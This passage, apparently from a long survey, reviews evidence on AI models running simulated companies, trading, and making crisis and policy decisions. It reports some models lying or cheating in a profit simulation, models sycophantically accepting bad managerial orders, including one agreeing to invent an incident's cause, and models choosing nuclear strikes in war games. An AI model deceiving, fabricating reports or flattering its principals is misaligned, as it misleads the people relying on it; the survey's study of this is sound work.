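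The agent's instructions partly explain this behaviour, because they make its bank balance the only thing that counts. Such a loose goal resembles those set with the dial between accuracy and profit, which led to the most cheating in Köbis and colleagues' experiment. Misconduct was not necessary for success, however, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied. The simulation also has no courts or competition authorities, so its scores don't reflect what the other models' conduct would have cost a real owner.

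### Five hundred days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has the same name as Dai and colleagues' test but is a separate and much harder one. A model runs NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation ends if its cash falls below zero.

The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large customers and posts on simulated social media. Customers belong to 26 groups with different needs. A customer subscribes if the product is better than the minimum that customer would accept at that price. The model can't see these minimums or how satisfied its customers are, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales records. Mistakes often show up only weeks later. When NovaMind improves its product, competitors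 catch up, which raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of NovaMind's total improvement.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

| Bankruptcies in three runs | Models, with final cash in their best run |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Qwen 3.7 Max ($365,000), Gemini 3.5 Flash ($75,000), Kimi K2.6 ($44,000) |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million), Claude Opus 4.7 ($71,000), Claude Sonnet 5 ($64,000), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($38,000) |
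| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million), Claude Haiku 4.5 ($60,000), GLM 5.2 ($54,000), GPT-5.5 ($33,000) |
| 3 | GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 |

Only three models finished any run with more than their starting $1 million, and each also went bankrupt at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. If those three runs were typical, an investor with many such companies would end up with about $3.8 million for each million invested, but someone who owned only one would probably lose everything. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which suits the investor much better than the single owner.

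The final score also doesn't account for the state of the company at the end of the run, although most owners would want a business that could continue past day 500. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

A simple program made $15.8 million, more than any of the 16 language models. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use. The result resembles the old finding that formulas match or outperform experts, but the comparison was unfair to the models because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program and reported the best, while the models got no practice runs. Someone who already knows how NovaMind's market works can run the company by simple rules, but learning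 how the market works takes most of the judgment.

The better models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each customer group. Their early forecasts of cash four weeks ahead were also much more accurate than those of three weaker models. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors were slower to copy, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Fable 5 also kept revising its plans late into the run, whereas Opus 4.7 turned early to cutting costs and waiting.

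A company's results would also depend on the software through which the model works. Chen and colleagues mostly used a simple program that each week cleared the model's working memory except for its instructions and a file of its own notes. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked through their developers' coding tools, they took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse.

Fable 5's best run cost $265 in fees, so the bankruptcies would deter a company from using it more than the price would. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may go bankrupt less often.

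### Agreeing with the person in charge

In these simulations, the model is in charge. In most companies it answers to a manager, who may be wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is working for, even when that person is mistaken. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested it by hiding a bad order in each of three business problems:

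| Order | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" of a product meant for the whole world | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Move half of the customers from bottles to tubes without losing any bottle sales | Objected, then tried to comply | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
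| Invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

One scenario of each kind is not enough to rank the four models, which are all about a year old. Even so, it is worrying that three of them accepted the absurdly low target. A model that refuses to fabricate a report may still help carry out a bad strategy, and managers set poor targets far more often than they order fraud.

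Ozturk Birim and colleagues also studied unclear instructions, using 30 problems they wrote with vague goals, contradictions or missing facts. Management experts resolved these flaws in stages. Gemini recommended a decision at each stage, and another model scored its answers from 1 to 5. Resolving all the flaws raised the score for respecting the manager's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53, but the score for how practical the advice seemed hardly changed. A manager therefore cannot tell from a confident, practical plan whether it rests on a correct reading of the problem or a guess.

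As a check on the scoring, 16 practising managers rated some of the same advice. The average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.16, so if a company picks an AI adviser by asking one executive whether its advice is good, the answer may mostly reflect that executive's taste.

A sycophantic AI that adopts its manager's view has little real authority, since the manager in effect still decides. But it can give a manager who fears blame a well-argued endorsement of whatever the manager already wanted. The board would then mistake the manager's own judgment for agreement between the manager and the AI. A board could guard against this by asking the AI directly, without telling it what the manager prefers.

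### What a simulated market leaves out

The long simulations are the best evidence that models can keep a plan going. A year of Vending-Bench takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leading models work at a steady rate throughout. They can also deal with dishonest suppliers, at least by finding better ones. The evidence that models can adapt to shocks is weaker. GPT-4o failed at it in 2024, and Chen and colleagues found that removing NovaMind's competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested this way.

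These simulations barely test initiative, because their designers choose the business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the models choose it themselves and trade in the real world, and in early results they have lost money. None of the simulations tests how a model chooses among values either. A model running NovaMind never has to decide whether to close a plant to please its shareholders, because its only goal is to have as much cash as possible on day 500.

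Simulated people are also easier to deal with than real ones. NovaMind has no employees who resent a reorganisation or leave for a competitor. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because another language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real wholesaler would believe. Their own simulation mostly uses fixed equations, which prevents this but also rules out unexpected events such as a lawsuit or a new kind of product. The Cambridge game did include a pandemic, but its designers had planned it.

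The most serious gap in the evidence for the better-than-human requirement is the lack of a human comparison. Chen and colleagues report no results for human players, and Andon Labs ranks models against one another. A fair comparison would have experienced managers run NovaMind with the same records and tools and no practice beforehand. Without one, nobody can say whether going bankrupt in 25 of 48 attempts is worse than a human would do.

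## Investment decisions in historical tests and live markets

Researchers can compare any investor, human or AI, with an index fund, whereas the simulated companies have no such benchmark. The results depend heavily on the test. AI has often looked far better than professionals in tests on past prices, but most language models trading at live prices have lost money.

### Promising results on past data

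In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 company accounts without names or dates and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the next year. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for professional analysts. But a correct forecast does not guarantee a profit, because the share price may already reflect it.

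Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues simulated an "AI analyst" that used only public information to adjust mutual funds' portfolios every three months from 1990 to 2020. The human managers beat their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter, according to Stanford GSB. Fortune (2025) reports that the adjusted portfolios earned $17.1 million a quarter more than the managers' own, and that 93% of them beat the human manager over the fund's lifetime.

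CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) describes this AI as a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, rather than a language model. The researchers retrained it each year on the data available by then, so its predictions could not draw on later prices. But random forests date from 2001, so no fund could have used one in 1990. The AI also had no competitors making the same trades and moving prices against it. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what managers overlooked than of what a fund could earn with such a tool today.

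### How a model can remember the answer

Look-ahead leakage is another problem when language models are tested on past events, because their training data may include the outcomes. For example, a model asked in 2026 to simulate trading shares in 2021 may have been trained on text describing how that year turned out.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give an example from July 2020. Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The leak works like this:

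1. Journalists write about the surge for months, and a developer trains a model on their articles.
2. A researcher tests the model on July 2020. The test hides later prices but includes Kodak's name, the date and the headline.
3. The name and date alone make the model likely to answer "up", whatever it makes of the loan.
4. The researcher counts the purchase as a good forecast.

Gao and colleagues checked the third step by giving Llama 3.3 only Kodak's name, its stock-market code and the date. Asked whether the shares had gone up or down, or whether it did not know, the model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". They use the same question to measure a model's memory of any company on any day:

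memory = P(up) + P(down)

The memory score is close to 1 when the model commits to an answer and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". The average score dropped almost to zero for dates after the model's training cut-off in December 2023. Before the cut-off, a one-step improvement in the model's rating of a headline was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. A memory score one standard deviation higher strengthened that link by about a third. After the cut-off, memory made no clear difference.

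If a historical test is careless about when news came out, even a simple trading rule with no memory can benefit from future information. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to closing prices on the same date, but many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. When the rule had to wait for the next opening, it lost 0.07% per trade.

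### How much of the profit disappears

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, over a half-year period in 2021 and another in 2024. Only the 2024 period came after the model's training cut-off. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024 than in 2021. When the researchers altered important inputs, such as earnings reports and past prices, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

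Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, made a similar comparison with five technology companies. The table gives, in percentage points, each strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding the five companies' shares.

| Strategy | Six months of 2021 | Six months of 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
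| Pitinf-Large, with no knowledge after January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random bets | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary language models lost most or all of their lead. But the random bets, which don't rely on memory, also did ten points worse in 2024, so memory may explain only part of the models' decline. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model sold for such tests, kept its lead, though results from five shares over two short periods are little evidence of skill.

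Hiding company names is another way to look for leakage. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese shares in *From Knowing to Doing*. When one model could see a company's code, it called the company a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. Given the same numbers without the code, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. But hiding names and dates hardly changed its returns. When it could look up market data, it typically lost 2.1% with names and dates visible and 1.8% with them hidden.

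Wang also found that models can recall a period without profiting from it. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about how individual shares moved in 2022 had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cut-off. Yet showing the models real names raised their returns by only 1.3 points on average, and their main response was to hold more shares. The damage from leakage seems to vary widely between models and tasks, so researchers have to measure it each time.

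Testing a model only on dates after its training cut-off avoids the problem, but *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that those periods are too short for reliable conclusions. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains a separate model for each year on text available by then. Each is trained on about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, far fewer than a leading model, so this approach tests investment decisions by much weaker models.

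Many studies also do not report basic precautions. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 tests of trading agents and found that only 50 reported properly separating earlier from later data and only 47 reported trading costs.

### Picking shares or riding the market

An investor can make money without any skill by owning shares while the market rises. Economists separate the two with a regression:

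return above cash = α + β × (market return above cash) + style effects + chance

Here β is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The style effects come from favouring certain kinds of company, such as small or fast-growing ones, and α (alpha) is the remainder, attributed to choosing the right shares. If the market falls 18.6%, a portfolio that is half in cash loses about 9.3%, which beats the market but takes no skill.

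Wang applied this to 91 runs of six small and mid-sized language models. Each started with $100,000 and traded the shares of 56 large American companies about once a week, in three periods. These are average returns when the names were hidden:

| Trader | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
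| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The models did well in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant α, and the average α was −2.3% a year. The models' trades were no better than picking random companies in the same sectors, and in another test two of the models earned as much without news headlines as with them. In 2020 the models had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

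The trend-following rule's 67.4% return also overstates how well the rule works. The 56 companies are large today, so most of them did well after 2020, and holding equal amounts of all of them would have earned 40.1% that year.

Two runs of the same model, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each is not enough to rank them reliably. Wang did not test the strongest current models, but Zhu and colleagues tested ten leading ones from January 2024 to April 2026 and reached much the same conclusion. Market and style exposure explained most of the returns, and nine of the ten models lost value through their choice of shares.

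### Trading at live prices

In a live test, models can't already know what the market will do. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. They could borrow to make bets of up to 20 times their own money. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost the most, 63%.

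The next round gave eight models $10,000 in each of four two-week contests on American technology stocks. Together they lost about a third of the $320,000, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) notes that Qwen made only 43 trades when it won the first round, so a model's trading pattern in one market may not carry over to another.

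A contest can easily produce a profitable model by luck. If each of eight models has a one-in-three chance of making money, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 96%. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Other live tests have had similarly mixed results. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models started with $100,000 each and traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks. Their results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, and neither more trading nor more risk reliably led to higher returns. Live tests cannot be repeated on the same days, as *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out, so a newer model is never tested under quite the same conditions.

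*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest live record. Users put an average of about 1.4 ether, a cryptocurrency, into each of 3,505 accounts. Copies of one Qwen model then traded 12 highly speculative coins for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, and only 16% made a profit. Each exchange of one coin for another cost 2.3%, so moving a whole account into a coin and back 15 times would lose half of it even if prices never changed.

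Fees mattered less in the company's second group of agents, which traded mostly pretend money at live prices from June 2026. The group lost $217,000 and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over one week, 15% of these agents made money, compared with 53% of small human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how often small traders made money.

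Thousands of people therefore gave agents real money to trade without good evidence that the agents traded better than they did themselves. This is more consistent with people requiring an agent to be good enough than with requiring it to be better than a human, though some of them may have treated a contest in speculative coins as entertainment.

Defenders of AI trading reply that the contests are too short and the conditions too poor. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and better execution. Models also do better on narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025.

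Audited returns from a fund run by a language model would be much stronger evidence than any contest result, but a firm with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk wrote that no trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, and he expects that when one does work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Public evidence therefore probably overrepresents failures.

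### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

People often ask an AI for advice before making an investment decision themselves. In the Harvard Business Review article *Research*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) studied this with about 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what it would be a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT, the other half talked to colleagues, and everyone could revise their forecast.

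Participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers reassured people and that colleagues were more sceptical.

The model's own forecasting habits may have contributed. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent trends too far, make overoptimistic forecasts and give ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's shares had risen sharply, so a model that extends trends would encourage optimism. The test covered only one famous share, and optimism would have looked like good judgment in months when the price soared. The executives' rising confidence is more worrying, because it could lead them to bet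 more on a forecast that had not improved.

### What funds hand over and what they keep

Investment firms have long used software to split large orders into smaller trades and rank shares by statistical signals. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2026) uses American funds' holdings to estimate how closely the funds follow signals from a neural network. Language models now read news for trading firms and draft memos for hedge funds, but Bloomberg reports that firms still want people involved when real money is at stake. Sina describes a similar division in China, where language models gather information and write reports, while statistical systems and human reviewers handle trades and risk.

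People generally set the fund's mandate and risk limits and make its largest bets themselves, while delegating order splitting to AI systems. Splitting orders produces thousands of small results that a firm can score quickly. The mandate depends on what clients want, and a manager makes few concentrated bets, any one of which could ruin the fund. This division fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that principals delegate the decisions that matter least to them.

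An AI can still follow limits that people set. In one of Wang's tests, an instruction to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's money in stocks by 30 percentage points. Other instructions fail, such as the one requiring Barton and colleagues' agents to work out how far a price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. Agents that stated the figure took positions just as large as before, and the exchange closed 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not state it. A fund would be safer building its limits into the software that sends the orders.

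### When many investors use the same model

Shared errors make a market price less accurate, just as they do a board's average estimate. Suppose 100 investors each misjudge a share's value by about 10%, and any two investors' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average estimate is:

10% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100)

If 100 investors estimate an asset's value and each one's error has a standard deviation of 10%, the error in their average estimate has a standard deviation of 1% when their errors are independent. This rises to about 7.1% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and to 10% when they all make the same mistake. In that last case, a price that reflects their average opinion would be no more accurate than one investor's estimate.

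Barton and colleagues saw agents crowd together in this way. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within one hour. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two accounts' portfolios rose from 30% to 47%, measured as the number of coins held by both divided by the number held by either.

Agents using the same model did not all trade the same way, though. In 93% of trades, other agents traded in the opposite direction within the same five minutes. The surrounding software can also cause shared errors. In the company's second group, the screen listed only the three fastest-rising assets, and agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth. Investors using different models on the same trading platform could therefore still crowd into the same assets.

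Models from different companies can trade in similar ways too. All five models that traded actively in Wang's test favoured shares with the best recent news, and on average the agents sold heavily during the 2020 crash. The test assumed that their orders barely affected prices. If such agents had managed a large part of the money in the market, their selling would have deepened the crash.

A good forecast becomes less profitable as more investors use it, because the first buyers push up the price for the rest. A fund that adopts a popular model late may get little of the profit and still lose money with everyone else when the model is wrong. Its manager might choose that model anyway, for fear of losing money when other funds don't.

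## Public policy and crisis decisions in simulations

Investors can judge a fund manager against an index fund, but there is no such benchmark for a government's decision to close a hospital. The closure saves money and lengthens ambulance journeys, and people disagree about how much extra journey time a given saving justifies. Any effect on deaths takes years to appear in the statistics, and is then hard to separate from the effects of an ageing population or a bad winter for flu. Nobody sees how the region would have fared if the government had closed a different hospital.

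Some researchers put language models in charge of countries in invented crises, which shows what the models choose but not whether they choose well. Others ask models to predict the results of experiments and can check the predictions against the actual results, but a correct prediction does not determine which policy to adopt.

### War games in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some games opened with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no incident. The researchers repeated each version ten times with each of five models, using the same model for all eight countries in a game.

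Even without an opening incident, every model escalated at first. In those games, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by giving each kind of action a score, for example −2 for a step that calms things down, 12 for a non-violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear strike. One nuclear strike therefore counts the same as five non-violent escalations. They also tried two other scales, but any scale requires somebody to decide how bad one harm is compared with another, which is a large part of making a policy decision.

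For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The more advanced models resembled the experts less, but this doesn't show that their choices were worse, because the researchers designed the game to have no best choice.

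The instructions sometimes had odd effects. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often and GPT-4 held fire less often. All three models chose more aggressive actions when they had to write out the team's discussion first. But describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no clear difference, and the simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another.

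### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action with a more drastic one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

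The first three columns of figures give the share of each model's games, and the last two exclude games a model played against itself. Tactical weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
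| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a smaller nuclear action into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn. Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes, and no model picked one, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only 25% of the time.

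GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne attributes this to time pressure but acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could be responsible. The rules may also have encouraged nuclear use. A player about to lose on the final turn has little reason to hold back, because the game ends before anyone has to deal with the aftermath. Payne had no human players, so it is unclear whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

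A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about crises, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

Longer games give a model more chances to use nuclear weapons, which explains some of the gap between the two studies. A model that used them on 2% of turns, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. In Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns, the actual rates were 64% to 86%. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference between its results must come mostly from the setting, such as facing an opponent that also escalates. A defence ministry therefore cannot expect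 a rate from either study to hold for its own use.

Answers also changed when the setting stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

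The country being advised mattered more. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use and because calling it one "would require a neutral reference point".

### Predicting what a policy will do

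Forecasts of experiments can be checked against the results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 Americans. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and the difference in their later answers is the message's effect. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version, and took the difference between the simulated answers as its prediction of the effect.

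Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so look-ahead leakage, which inflated the results of many trading agents, does not explain this success.

A high correlation means that GPT-4 ranked the effects well, but its estimates of their size could still be far off. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version later published in *Nature*, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose a vaccination campaign is worth its cost only if it raises uptake by at least three percentage points. If GPT-4 predicts four points and the real effect is two, a government that runs the campaign wastes its money, even if GPT-4 correctly picked the best of ten messages.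 Bickley also reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the members of small groups making foreign-policy decisions, some as equals and some as advisers to a leader. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons, but the size of the response could be wrong.

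Reading a message is also much simpler than living under a policy. Vivalt (2026) tested models on questions closer to policy in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* The 1,459 questions came from 36 economics papers, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models saw only the researchers' plans, and the results came out after the models' training cut-offs. On the newest papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Predicting the average effect from the other papers every time gave a median error of 0.082.

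The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also roughly right. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time. The chief financial officers in Duke's survey did far worse with their ranges for the stock market, but that is a different kind of question, and Vivalt did not put these questions to human forecasters. A model with errors this small would probably still help a ministry whose officials are as optimistic about their own programmes as those who ran Turkey's job training.

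The effects of closing a hospital would be harder to forecast than the results of a trial. A trial's plan sets out who gets what and what the researchers will measure, and Vivalt found that models tended to do better when the plan was longer. A government also needs to know who will be hurt most, for instance whether longer journeys harm elderly patients more than young ones, and models may be weaker at predicting this. *The AI interviewer* cites a study of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

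*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, with simulated members that read economic data, debate and vote. It correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions (93.75%) at the 2023 and 2024 meetings. Always predicting no change would have got nine right. A model trained after 2024 could also have reproduced some of the decisions from its training data.

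Even a perfect score here would show only that the simulation agrees with the committee, not that an AI would set better interest rates. If the real committee raised rates too late, so would the simulated one. The same limit applies to *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), which judges its simulation partly by how closely it behaves like the real members, and to *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), whose stated goal is to reproduce the committee's decisions.

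### Choosing among people's interests

One calculation in Vivalt's study selects the most promising tenth of the effects. A footnote explains that it ignores differences in cost and values every outcome equally per standard deviation, so a gain in school attendance counts the same as an equally large gain in income. This simplification is reasonable for a study of forecasting, but a finance ministry that used the list to allocate money would be making a choice about how much each outcome matters.

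Suppose a region has to close one of two hospitals and an AI forecasts the effects perfectly. The numbers are invented.

| Hospital closed | People affected | Extra deaths a year | Added risk per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 300,000 | 12 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Rural | 20,000 | 8 | 40 in 100,000 |

A government that wants the fewest deaths closes the rural hospital, but one that mainly wants to spare anyone a large added risk closes the city hospital. Let w be the number of city deaths the government counts as equal to one rural death. This number can't be determined from a forecast. The two closures are equally bad when 8 × w = 12, so the government should close the rural hospital if w is below 1.5 and the city hospital if w is above 1.5.

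This leads to an argument against delegating such choices on grounds of accuracy:

1. Calling one decision-maker more accurate than another requires a standard that does not depend on what either of them chose.
2. Forecasts have one, because people can later count the deaths.
3. The choice of w has no neutral standard. Any score for it already assumes how much each group's interests should count, which is the very thing people disagree about.
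4. A high score would therefore show only that the AI agrees with whoever designed the scoring, so accuracy cannot be the reason for letting it choose w.

The argument is narrower than it might seem. If closing a third hospital would cost more money and lead to more deaths in both places, choosing it would be a mistake whatever w is, and an AI might be better than people at avoiding such mistakes. It might also apply w more consistently across closures. If moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers believe, an AI could be closer to the right w than a minister is. But showing this would first require agreement on how to recognise the right answer.

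An AI could also try to predict which hospital the residents would vote to close, and a vote would show whether the prediction was right. But the 300,000 people in the city could outvote the 20,000 in the countryside. This raises another question about whose interests count, namely whether a majority should decide who bears the larger risk.

A natural reply is that governments already leave choices like this to unelected officials. Central bankers decide how much unemployment to risk to bring down inflation, and health managers decide which services to cut. They have authority because an elected government appointed them, gave them a task and can replace them. Nobody asks them to prove that their values are accurate, so it seems unfair to demand that of an AI.

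The reply is right that accuracy is unnecessary, but then the other grounds for trusting officials matter more, and an AI does less well on some of them. Suppose the minister could leave the closure decision to a board of health managers or to an AI. Residents of the rural town can summon the managers to a public meeting and ask why they set w below 1.5, and the managers know they could lose their jobs over it. The AI could answer the same questions, perhaps more patiently, but it has nothing to lose if the answer is bad, so a person still has to be accountable for the decision.

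The managers' w comes from people the government chose, while the AI's may come from its vendor's training, as the ranking of shareholders and customers did in Park's experiments. The AI's w could also change with the wording of the request. If every region used the same model, one company's training could influence closures across the country.

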